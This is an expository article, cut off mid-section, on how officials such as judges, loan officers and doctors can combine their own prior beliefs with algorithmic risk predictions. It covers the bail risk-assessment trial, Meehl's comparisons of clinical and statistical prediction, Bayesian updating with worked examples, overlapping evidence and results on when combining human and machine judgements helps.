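# Combining human prior beliefs with machine predictions in institutional decisions

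## The decision-maker, her own beliefs and the machine's prediction

Courts, banks, hospitals and welfare agencies often give a statistical prediction to the official who decides a case. It might be the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, a borrower will default or a patient has a particular disease. The official usually makes the final decision, and she has her own beliefs about the case. Statisticians, economists, psychologists and lawyers have asked when she should use the prediction and how much weight to give it relative to her own beliefs. They have also measured what officials do with predictions in practice.

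### A bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at an arrested person's first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without any payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit with the court first. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in which the judge received a computed risk assessment for only some of these hearings.

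The assessment was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for American courts. It estimates whether the person will fail to appear in court, whether the police will arrest the person again before trial, and whether that new arrest will be for violence. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official guide to the tool, lists nine inputs, nearly all about criminal history (pending charges, earlier convictions, earlier missed court dates, an earlier sentence to incarceration). Age is the only demographic input, so the tool does not use race or gender. The score for failure to appear uses four of the nine inputs: a pending charge, any prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and an older missed date. Each adds points, and the total converts to a scale from 1 to 6.

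The judge had more information than the tool. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, she had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and often information from a paralegal's interview with the arrested person. A statute also required her to consider the person's ties to the community. She could accept the tool's recommendation, modify it or ignore it.

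How much a judge knows beyond the score depends on local procedure. In the Utah counties that *Triage Score* (2026) covers, the judge made the first release decision from a paper file, without a live hearing. The file held the charges, the officer's affidavit, the results of any criminal history search the judge chose to run and, in half of the study design, the PSA. Utah's software could not read some records from other states, and it produced no score for people who had them. A judge can see that a score is missing, but a missing fact is harder to notice when the score looks complete.

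### From a score to a decision

A prediction (or score) here means the machine's estimate of an outcome for one case. A score is calibrated when the chances it assigns match what happens. For example, of all the people given a 20% chance of missing court, about 20 in 100 miss it. Calibration is a property of many cases, so a calibrated score can still be badly off for one person. It is also a weak standard by itself, because a tool that assigned every defendant the county's average rate would be calibrated but would not help the judge decide whom to release.

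A prediction alone does not settle what the judge should do, because she can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Courts find out about false negatives but rarely about false positives, because once the judge has demanded cash, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved without that demand.

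The decision threshold is the predicted chance above which the official takes the harsher or more cautious course, and it depends on how bad each mistake is. Write $p$ for the chance of the bad outcome on a signature bond, $a$ for the cost of a false positive and $b$ for the cost of a false negative. If cash bail prevented the bad outcome altogether (a simplification), then imposing it would carry an expected cost of $(1-p)a$, and a signature bond an expected cost of $pb$. Cash bail is the better choice when

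$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Someone who thinks a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive should therefore impose cash bail when the chance exceeds 20%, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should do so only when it exceeds 50%. We can't use data on defendants to determine which of them weighs the errors correctly.

With the PSA, a separate set of rules sets the threshold and turns scores into recommendations. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the tool, reports that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose these rules together, taking into account policy goals, statutes and the services they can pay for. Scoring is the same everywhere, but because the rules vary, two counties can give the same defendant the same scores and different recommendations.

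An institution can apply a prediction and its rule directly, which is automation, or have a human decide after seeing them, which is assistance. Dane County used assistance, and an override there was any decision that differed from the recommendation. For cases where the judge saw no printout, Ben-Michael and colleagues computed what the tool would have recommended. Her decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of those cases, compared with 24.5% of the cases where she saw the printout. Most of the departures were lenient. With the printout, she gave a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail in 17.1% of cases and did the reverse in 7.4%.

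Those figures alone do not show why she departed from the tool. She may have agreed with it about the risk but thought that mistakenly imposing cash bail was worse than the county's rules assumed. Or she may have believed the risk was different from the tool's estimate.

### Two kinds of belief

A prior belief is what the decision-maker thinks likely before she sees the machine's prediction. It can draw on case information, which is what she knows about this particular case, whether or not the machine has it too, and on general expectations about cases or people of a certain kind. The 30.1% is a rough measure of how far the judge's prior beliefs and her threshold, taken together, lay from the tool's.

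Suppose a young man has a low score for failure to appear, and 10% of people with that score miss a hearing. The rules recommend a signature bond. The judge puts the man's chance of missing a hearing at 50% and imposes cash bail.

In one version of the story, according to the officer's affidavit, the man was carrying a one-way ticket abroad for the next morning and said he would not be back. The PSA does not take tickets into account. If the affidavit is accurate, the judge knows something that distinguishes him from others with the same score, and her estimate is probably better than the tool's.

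In another version, there is no ticket, but the judge believes that young men from the defendant's ethnic group tend to disappear before trial. The override and the 50% are the same, but she knows nothing that distinguishes this man from other members of the group, so she would raise her estimate for all of them. If the belief is false or exaggerated, it adds an error to every such case she hears. Even if it is true on average, she is still treating him worse because of his ethnicity. Ethnic groups, like those defined by race or gender, are normally protected groups, which the law shields from certain kinds of unequal treatment.

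The line between the two is less clear than this pair of stories suggests. Both the ticket and the man's ethnicity are facts about him, and any fact about a case needs some generalisation before it bears on the outcome. Even the ticket matters only because people who buy one-way tickets usually mean to use them. But the ticket is an unusual fact from which almost anyone would draw the same inference, whereas his ethnicity is commonplace and the whole change in the estimate comes from the judge's belief about the group. Community ties, which the judge must weigh under the Wisconsin statute, fall somewhere between. A man's steady job is a detail from his own interview, but how much a steady job lowers the chance of a missed hearing is a general question that could be answered better from court records than from one judge's memory.

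Case information can also mislead the judge. The affidavit is one officer's account, written to justify an arrest. Some of the information in the file is also already reflected in the score. If the judge raises her estimate because the file shows two missed court dates, then raises it again because of a high score based on the same two dates, she has counted them twice.

Much writing on the subject does not separate a decision-maker's general expectations from her information about a particular case. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, note that people often value the human in such systems for "domain knowledge", which covers both her intuition about the problem and any additional information she observes. Their mathematical model includes only general expectations. The decision-maker holds a prior belief about $\mu(x,g)$, the average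 outcome among people with features $x$ in group $g$, and has no additional information about the individual case. A machine prediction can use the same features and group label. A biased decision-maker in this model believes the difference between groups is larger than it is on average in the data. The model is therefore well suited to studying prejudice, but by design it leaves out the benefit that a well-informed official might add.

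### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers compared human judgement with formulas long before machine learning. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 parolees by counting how many of 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable or unfavourable to success. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

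The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By clinical prediction he meant a person weighing the evidence in her head, and by statistical (or actuarial) prediction a formula or table that combines it mechanically. The formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one study, and Grove and Meehl later judged that the exception rested on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces passages in which Meehl qualified this result. He wrote that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and that he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were.

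The same book contains the best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would set the equation aside. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may contain none, but anyone can see that this one will keep him at home. The one-way ticket is the same kind of fact. The general case for human overrides depends on how often officials learn such facts, and on whether they can tell them from facts that merely feel important.

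In the early studies, clinicians often had plenty of case information but gained little from it. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors had the same two numbers plus a personality inventory, an interest test, an eight-page form about things like hobbies and study space, and an interview with each student. For women, the two methods did about equally well: the counsellors' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with actual grades, and the equation's had 0.70. For men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation. In 1954 Meehl saw no significant difference between the methods, while Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant, but neither reading suggests that the interview helped.

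In another study in Meehl's survey, skilled readers of case interviews rated a set of fairly complex factors, and a crude formula that added up their ratings predicted the clients' progress with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their forecasts had no validity and they disagreed with one another. This suggests that they could identify what mattered in a case but could not combine it into a valid forecast. If that holds more widely, an institution might do better to have officials record what they observe and let a formula combine it.

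Later reviews supported the 1954 result. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated it for a wide scientific readership in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Grove and Meehl then counted 136 studies in medicine and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference was roughly 60% correct against 50%. Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, with slightly different counts and the same conclusion. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl looked for a field or type of expert where human judgement did reliably better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little or no difference.

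These comparisons test a person against a formula, whereas the judge in Dane County has the formula's answer when she decides. Grove and Meehl dismissed the reply "we use both" as a compromise that avoided the practical question of how to combine the facts about a given individual. But a person can treat the formula's output as one of those facts, and the tally of 64, 64 and 8 does not measure how well people combine it with the others.

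Meehl's book did include one early test, a study by Melton in which fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 new students after interviews lasting up to an hour. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction, their own forecasts still tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. The formula did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl similarly held that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. But with so few direct tests, it remained unclear whether officials with better information than a college counsellor's interview notes could improve on a formula. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not change her misclassification rate, and that the recommendation alone tended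 to do worse than she did.

### Why institutions keep a human

The obvious reason to let a person make the final decision is that she has information the machine lacks, and courts that use the PSA give this reason. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a public leaflet from California, describes a judge who also hears the prosecutor and the defence and considers the defendant's circumstances. This argument can be tested. If officials' overrides make decisions less accurate, it fails for those officials and that kind of case.

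Accountability is a different kind of reason to leave decisions to humans. In a talk on the Dane County work, Imai (2025) observed that people leave high-stakes decisions to humans even when human decisions can be suboptimal, and suggested that we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable. A defendant can ask a judge for her reasons and appeal against them. That may be worth some loss of accuracy, but an institution that relies on this argument should know how large that loss is and which defendants bear it.

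The law sometimes settles who decides. Gillis and colleagues cite the European Union's 2021 proposal to regulate AI, which would require humans to retain authority over high-risk decisions. Under such a rule, the judge, who has a score of 2, a file and an opinion of her own, must still work out how much the score should change her opinion.

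## How a prediction should be combined with a prior belief

If the official knows how informative the score is, they can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to calculate how much to change their prior belief. The rule is easiest to apply with odds. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. For each new piece of evidence, the official multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often that evidence appears in cases where the event happens divided by how often it appears in cases where the event doesn't happen.

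### A loan application

At one bank, 10% of borrowers default. A loan officer interviews an applicant who mentions that he has changed jobs three times this year. Suppose borrowers who default mention frequent job changes three times as often as borrowers who repay. The interview then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, or a 25% chance of default. This 25% is the officer's prior belief, which combines a general expectation (the 10%) with case information (the job changes).

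Next she sees the bank's score, which is high. Defaulters receive such a score four times as often as people who repay, so its likelihood ratio is 4. This raises the odds of default to 12 to 9, or a 57% chance.

The interview and the score are separate reasons to think this man riskier than the usual 10%, so together they should raise the estimate above what either implies alone. The interview gives 25%. For an applicant about whom the bank knew nothing else, the score would mean odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. Averaging the two figures gives 28%, which is too low because it is below the 31% from the score alone. Multiplying the odds behind the two figures gives 13%, which is also wrong because it counts the 10% base rate twice.

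The 57% is correct only if the interview and the score are independent once the outcome is fixed. That means that among borrowers who default, those who mention job changes score no higher than the rest, and that the same holds among borrowers who repay. Suppose instead that the bank's model reads applicants' account statements, where job changes show up as irregular salary payments. Part of the high score then repeats what the man said in the interview. Write $D$ for default, $R$ for repayment, $h$ for what the officer learned and $s$ for the score. The general formula is

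$$\frac{P(D\mid h,s)}{P(R\mid h,s)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(h\mid D)}{P(h\mid R)}\times\frac{P(s\mid D,h)}{P(s\mid R,h)}.$$

The last ratio compares only people who gave this sort of interview. If defaulters in this group get such a score 1.5 times as often as the others, the odds of default are 4.5 to 9, or a 33% chance. The ratio can even fall below 1. If people with three job changes usually score worse than this applicant did, his high score slightly lowers the chance of default.

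The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result, so the overlapping case can also be worked out starting with the score. The interview and the score together have a ratio of 4.5. The score alone has a ratio of 4, which leaves the interview a ratio of only 1.125. An officer who copied the score and ignored the interview would arrive at 31%, close to the correct 33%, while one who counted both in full would arrive at 57%. If the interview's remaining ratio were exactly 1, the score would already contain everything the officer knew, and she should adopt it.

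An officer's general expectations, such as her beliefs about self-employed applicants as a class, are often rougher versions of something the model has estimated from thousands of applicants. The remaining ratio for such a belief should be close to 1, unless she has reason to think that the bank's data are out of date or distorted. A fact about this applicant that never entered the database can justify a large ratio.

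### Estimates of amounts

Some predictions are quantities, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital or an applicant's spare monthly income next year. Here each source should get weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. If the official's prior belief is $m_0$ with precision $\tau_0$, and the machine's estimate is $m_1$ with precision $\tau_1$ and independent errors, the combined estimate is

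$$\frac{\tau_0 m_0+\tau_1 m_1}{\tau_0+\tau_1},$$

and its precision is $\tau_0+\tau_1$. The formula is exact when both sources have normally distributed errors.

Suppose a loan officer expects an applicant to have €600 a month to spare, with a standard error of €200, and the machine's estimate is €900, with a standard error of €100. The machine's standard error is half as large, so its precision (one divided by the squared standard error) is four times as high, and its estimate gets four fifths of the weight. The combined estimate is €840, with a standard error of about €89. Many statistical forecasts are already pulled towards the average applicant, and in that case the combination must count that average only once.

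Gillis and colleagues use this kind of updating in their model of an official with wrong beliefs about a group. Her prior belief is a normal distribution, and the prediction is an average over past cases, so the prediction should get more weight when it is based on more cases. They say that combining human priors with predictions can improve accuracy even where no institution requires a human to decide.

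### Why a free prediction should not make decisions worse

Suppose the bank earns €2,000 if the applicant repays the loan and loses €3,000 if he defaults. The threshold for refusing him is then a default probability of $2{,}000/(2{,}000+3{,}000)$, or 40%. After the interview the officer puts his chance of default at 25%, so without a score she lends, and the bank's expected profit is €750.

Now she looks at an independent score before deciding. It is high for 60% of defaulters and 15% of people who repay, which gives the likelihood ratio of 4. About 26% of applicants like this one get a high score. She refuses them because their chance of default is 57%, and she lends to the rest, whose chance is 14%. Her expected profit per applicant rises to €975, so the score is worth €225 per applicant to her.

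With the overlapping score, the same calculation gives a value of zero. A high score puts the applicant's probability of default at 33% and a low one puts it below 25%, so she should lend either way. The score is still informative about default, but it is useful to her only if it could move her estimate across the threshold.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the proof to the order of two operations. Let $g(k,j)$ be the expected payoff of decision $j$ when the score turns out to be $k$, multiplied by the chance of that score. Then

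$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

On the left side, the official sees the score and then chooses the best decision for it, while on the right she must choose one decision for all scores. She can always ignore the score and make the decision she would have made without it, so the left side cannot be smaller. It is larger only if different scores call for different decisions. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of the argument to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

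The guarantee holds on average, as calculated with the official's own probabilities, so an accurate score will still mislead her about some applicants. The guarantee also depends on conditions that real officials may not meet.

A loan officer has to know how reliable the score is. If she gives it a likelihood ratio of 4 when the correct ratio is 1.2, she will refuse people she should have lent to.

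A loan officer who combines a score with her own belief has to allow for the evidence they share. If she treats an overlapping score as independent, she will believe that a high-scoring applicant has a 57% chance of default and turn him down. His real chance is 33%, and lending to him would have earned €333 on average. She would have lent without the score, so it made her decisions worse even though it was accurate and free.

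The ratio also has to match the outcome the officer cares about. A bank's score may predict whether a borrower will miss a payment in the first year, while she wants to know whether he will repay over five years. She can still use the score as evidence, but the ratio of 4 applies to the first-year outcome, so she needs a different ratio for repayment over five years.

Finally, she must not have given the true outcome a prior probability of zero. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever she multiplies them by, so an officer who is certain that a family friend will never default cannot revise that belief, whatever the score.

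Skyrms also assumes that looking at something does not change it. He gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello is sure the match is dry because he lit it earlier to check, but lighting it used it up.

The proof also leaves out the effort of gathering information, and in practice a score often arrives before the official has read the file or ordered tests. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, examine a doctor in this position. In their example, 10% of patients have a severe condition for which treatment does 3 units of good, 30% have a mild one for which it does 1 unit of good, and 60% have one for which it does 3 units of harm. Without a machine, the doctor gathers further diagnostic information before she decides. Her decisions are then worth an average of 0.364 units per patient, and the effort of gathering the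 information is equivalent to a loss of 0.244 units.

If the doctor is then given a machine that identifies the severe condition perfectly, she treats every patient it flags. Treatment would harm two out of three of the remaining patients, so she withholds it from all of them and stops investigating, which leaves patients with the mild condition untreated. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. Her behavior is still rational, because the effort she saves outweighs the loss in decision quality for her, but her patients are worse off.

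If the cost of investigation follows the broad family of formulas that Chen and colleagues use, this can happen only when three or more states matter, not when there are just two, such as default and repayment. An institution that introduces a score should therefore check whether officials still read files and order tests, as well as whether they decide correctly.

### Overlap and the value of a second opinion

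The loan example contains two separate quantities: what the score could add to the officer's knowledge, and what she loses by using it badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a general theory from them. They define the value of a source of information as the amount by which it would reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly, compared with the best decision made with no information about the case at all. Write $v(H)$ for the value of what the human knows, $v(A)$ for the value of the machine's prediction alone, and $v(A,H)$ for the value of the two together. The marginal value of the prediction is

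$$v(A\mid H)=v(A,H)-v(H).$$

An institution choosing a tool to assist its staff should care about this marginal value, $v(A\mid H)$. Vendors and benchmarks usually report something closer to $v(A)$. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of $v(A\mid H)$ to $v(A)$ can take any value from zero upwards. For example, a model that reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist may be accurate but add almost nothing to what she sees.

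Their example of the opposite extreme is a rare disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the machine each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. A flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70, which raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 70:999, a 6.5% chance. If the treatment is so dangerous that doctors require a 50% chance before starting it, one flag is never enough, so neither source has decision value by itself. Two independent flags raise the odds to 4,900:999, an 83.1% chance. Doctors can then treat, so the machine's marginal value is large.

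This example depends heavily on the doctor and the machine making independent errors. Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease, and both doctor and machine flag 490 of them. The doctor also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 healthy people. If the machine's false alarms are independent of the doctor's, it flags about 100 of those 9,990, so 490 of the 590 patients with two flags, or 83%, are ill. But false alarms often have a common cause, such as a harmless shadow on a scan. If the machine flagged half of the healthy people whom the doctor flags, while the separate accuracy of each stayed the same, about 5,000 healthy patients would have two flags, and the chance that a patient with two flags is ill would fall to 9%.

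To measure shared evidence, Amin and colleagues picture the world as a large pool of small, equally informative cues. The human's judgement is the average of the cues she has, and the prediction is the average of the machine's. The overlap coefficient is

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{cues behind the prediction that the human already has}}{\text{all cues behind the prediction}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ everything in the prediction is new to her, and at $\lambda=1$ nothing is. Suppose she has ten cues and the machine has ten, five of which are hers too, so that $\lambda$ is one half. Her precision is $\tau_H=10$ and the machine's is $\tau_A=10$, counting one unit per cue. In the model, the precision that the prediction adds to hers is

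$$\tilde\tau=\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A-\lambda^2/\tau_H},$$

which comes to 3.3 units. The machine has five cues that she lacks, but the prediction is worth only about three and a third of them even if she uses it perfectly. She sees a single number in which new and old cues are mixed, and she cannot fully separate them. This suggests that an institution might gain something by showing officials what went into a score.

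A better model does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If the machine keeps drawing cues at random from the same pool of records, it finds new and familiar ones in roughly constant proportions, and $\lambda$ stays about the same. $\lambda$ changes when the machine gets access to a new kind of data or officials change what they pay attention to. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what the human misses instead of the outcome as a whole.

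The realised gain from giving someone a prediction is then

$$\text{realised gain}=v(A\mid H)-\text{cost of misuse}.$$

This split holds almost by definition. The theorem adds that, for common measures of error such as squared error, the loss from misuse equals the average distance between her decision and the one an ideal user would have made with the same information. When that loss exceeds the marginal value, she would have done better without the prediction. This was true of the officer who counted the overlapping score in full, because the score's marginal value was zero and the officer lost €333 on every high-scoring applicant.

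Amin and colleagues work out the cost for one kind of misuse, which experiments have found in practice: dependence neglect, or "correlation neglect" in their paper. Their official knows how accurate she and the machine are but treats the two as independent, although they rest partly on the same evidence. If less than half of the machine's evidence is already hers, the prediction improves her estimates anyway. If more than half is, a weak machine makes her worse, and it begins to help only once

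$$\tau_A>(2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H),$$

where $\tau_0$ is the precision of her general expectation. When her case information and her general expectation are equally precise and the overlap is two thirds, the machine has to be at least two thirds as precise as her own case information before she should see it. The cut-off at one half comes from a model with equal cues and normal errors, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a courtroom. But the direction is plausible more generally: a weak tool that repeats what experienced staff know is the one most likely to do harm.

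### When nobody knows how the errors are related

To use a prediction perfectly, an official must know how accurate she is, how accurate the machine is, and in which cases each tends to be right when they disagree. Learning the last of these requires records of her judgements, the machine's predictions and the outcomes for the same cases, which few institutions have.

The usual shortcut is to assume independence. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that merges a classifier's probabilities with a person's verdict under this assumption. The method needs separate records of how the classifier and the person performed, but the records need not cover the same cases. The loan example shows what can go wrong when the assumption is false.

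Calibration does not solve the problem either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn the probabilities of two or more calibrated forecasters into a yes-or-no classification. They prove that a rule cannot guarantee even the accuracy of the worst forecaster in every setting unless it essentially always follows the same forecaster. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident forecaster are each less accurate than the worst forecaster in some settings.

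In a hypothetical example, a lender to risky customers has 20 applicants, and an officer and a machine each estimate the chance that an applicant will repay.

| Officer's estimate | Machine's estimate | Applicants | Number who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 9 | 4 |

The officer and the machine are both calibrated. Of the ten applicants whom the officer puts at 90%, nine repay, and of the ten she puts at 40%, four do. The same is true of the machine. If each predicts repayment whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is correct for 15 of the 20 applicants. They disagree about two applicants, and averaging their estimates gives 65% for each, so the averaging rule predicts that both will repay. Neither does, and the rule is correct for only 14 applicants. Someone who had seen these outcomes would predict default whenever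 the officer and the machine disagreed, and would be correct for 16. But in another town, the two applicants they disagreed about might both repay, and the separate track records of the officer and the machine would be the same.

The theorem allows one exception. If a calibrated forecaster is completely certain, it is safe to follow her whatever the others think. This fits Meehl's professor with the broken leg, and it supports a division of labour in which the machine decides and the human corrects only obvious errors. The exception does not cover an official who is 95% sure, because she may be right much less often than that in the cases where the machine disagrees with her.

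de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Their decision-maker understands each source separately, knows nothing about how they are related, and wants the best guarantee against the worst possible relationship. With two states and two possible decisions, she should use the better source and ignore the other. In their example, a health agency must decide when to give a Covid drug to patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. It helps Covid patients by 30 units and harms flu patients by 20. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and fever in 50% and 90%. Treating everyone with a cough is worth 8.5 units per patient, and treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5.

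If the two symptoms were independent within each disease, the agency's best rule would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, and it would be worth 8.75. With the least favourable relationship between the symptoms, the same rule would be worth 7.5. By using it instead of ignoring one symptom, the agency would risk losing 1 unit to gain 0.25. Ignoring a source is not always best when there are more decisions to make. For example, if the agency also had a drug for flu, it could use the cough to decide about the Covid drug and the fever to decide about the flu drug.

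Both results protect against the worst case, which an official may reasonably think unlikely. They show that guaranteeing a successful combination requires some knowledge of the joint errors, or a justified assumption about them, but they do not show that combining usually fails.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, give a rule for using a machine's predictions that is certain to beat the decision-maker's own judgement on average, provided that her errors and the machine's are not positively correlated. She can compare the machine's predictions with her own on as many cases as she likes, but she does not know how closely the machine's predictions track the truth, and assumes only that they track it at least a little. She first works out what the machine would be expected to predict, given her own estimate. If the actual prediction is higher or lower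 than that, she moves her estimate in the same direction by a small, cautious fraction of the difference.

Moving an officer's estimate toward the machine's prediction works when their errors are uncorrelated, because a surprising prediction then tells her about something she has missed. If their errors are positively correlated, the same adjustment can be in the wrong direction. For example, if the machine makes the officer's own mistakes in exaggerated form, a prediction higher than she expected most likely means that both the prediction and her estimate are too high, so she should lower her estimate.

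Positive correlation does not rule out a guaranteed gain, but the condition becomes stricter. Let $\delta$ be the smallest covariance between the prediction and the truth that she considers possible, and $\gamma$ the largest covariance between the two sets of errors. For estimates of a quantity judged by squared error, with normally distributed errors, a rule of this kind is certain to help if and only if

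$$\gamma<\delta\times\frac{\text{variance of her errors}}{\text{total variance of her estimates}}.$$

The fraction on the right is small when she is good at the job, so an expert can safely rely on the machine only if she and the machine share very little error. A poor judge can tolerate more shared error, but much of the gain then comes from replacing her judgement, which Byun and Wilder describe as a step towards automation.

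They also measured the correlation between the errors of people and those of OpenAI's language models. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation was 0.96, and the cautious rule gained nothing over the best use of the human forecasts alone. Some correlation is hard to avoid with yes-or-no questions, because two forecasters who both answer 60% are wrong by the same amount whatever each of them knows. For the predicted results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and the rule reduced the squared error by about 3%. Telling the model to reason against the obvious answer changed that correlation to −0.34, and the reduction grew to about 6%. Of the twelve different instructions tried, this was the only one that changed the sign.

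Other recent comparisons have similar results. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI decisions seems to work when the two are uncorrelated. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), adding the best human's forecasts of how new ventures would fare to the best model's brought no improvement, and mixing weaker forecasters with stronger ones generally made the result worse. None of these forecasters was an official with an affidavit or an interview that the machine had never seen. Such an official's errors may be less like the machine's, but an institution can only find out by measuring them.

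*Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) shows that Good's theorem does not hold for people who cannot put exact numbers on their beliefs, under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. On these theories, an official who will say only that a score's likelihood ratio is between 1 and 4 might rationally decline to look at the score, even if looking is free.

### Wrong beliefs about how the model was trained

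When an official's decision will change the predicted outcome, the same prediction can support opposite decisions, depending on what the official believes about the training data. For example, a model may predict that a cancer patient will survive two months. If the model was trained on patients who had very little treatment, heavy treatment may extend this patient's life. If it was trained on patients who had the heaviest treatment available, the doctor should probably offer palliative care instead.

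*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a doctor who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a model's prediction. The model estimates survival from a patient's characteristics but does not take treatment as an input. The doctor first uses the prediction to revise her beliefs about past patients and about how well the drug works. She then chooses between doses of 10 and 20 units, and gives the larger dose only if she expects it to add more than five months of survival. In the simulation each unit adds one month, so the larger dose adds ten months over the smaller one and is the right choice.

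When the doctor was wrong only about the drug, the prediction helped. She noticed that it did not fit her expectations, corrected her view of the drug and chose better doses. When she was wrong about how past patients had been treated, the prediction could do harm, even though the statistical model was correctly specified.

The simulation's equations show why. For a typical patient, past doctors gave 12 units on average, and the model predicts 16 months. Suppose this doctor is sure that they gave 30. She correctly believes that each unit adds a month, so she would have expected 34 months. She can explain the shortfall only by concluding that a unit adds 0.4 months. The larger dose then seems to offer four extra months, less than her threshold of five, so she gives the smaller dose and the patient loses ten months. Without the prediction, she would have kept her correct belief about the drug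 and given the larger dose.

The doctor made no mistake in her reasoning, and a better calibrated model would not have saved this patient, because calibration concerns what happened under past treatment and she needed to know what would happen under a different one. The same problem can arise in lending. A default score may come from years in which staff telephoned every late payer, and a loan officer who does not know this could misjudge the risk of default without the calls.

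The simulations use made-up data, simple linear relationships and a single prediction, so they show that such harm is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. Nyberg and colleagues recommend fully documenting how a model was trained and training the people who use it. They also propose that, before adopting a model, an institution should ask prospective users what they believe about past practice, simulate each person's decisions with and without the prediction, and correct the beliefs that lead to worse outcomes. This check assumes that real users revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which would need testing.

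## Testing whether the human knows something the machine does not

An institution that records its officials' forecasts can test whether those forecasts contain information that is missing from the machine's predictions. Comparing the accuracy of the two can give the wrong answer, because an official may know something useful and still forecast badly.

Suppose a bank wants to predict how far an applicant's spare monthly income lies above or below the average. A good salary adds €1,000 and a poor one subtracts €1,000. Help from relatives adds €100, and having to support them subtracts €100. The machine has data only on salary, so it is always wrong by €100. The loan officer learns about both in an interview but adds €100 for each good sign and subtracts €100 for each bad one, so she is always wrong by €900. Yet anyone with both estimates can work out the exact answer. For example, when the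 machine's estimate shows that the salary is good, the officer's estimate is €200 above average if relatives help the applicant and exactly average if the applicant supports them.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar model to argue that a machine's greater accuracy is not enough to justify automation. It also provides a test for the kind of knowledge this officer has.

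### Pairs that look the same to the machine

A bank could run the test on past loans. For each loan, it needs the machine's inputs, the forecast the officer made before she saw the machine's score, and the outcome. It pairs borrowers whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair in which one borrower defaulted and the other repaid, the bank checks which one the officer had thought riskier.

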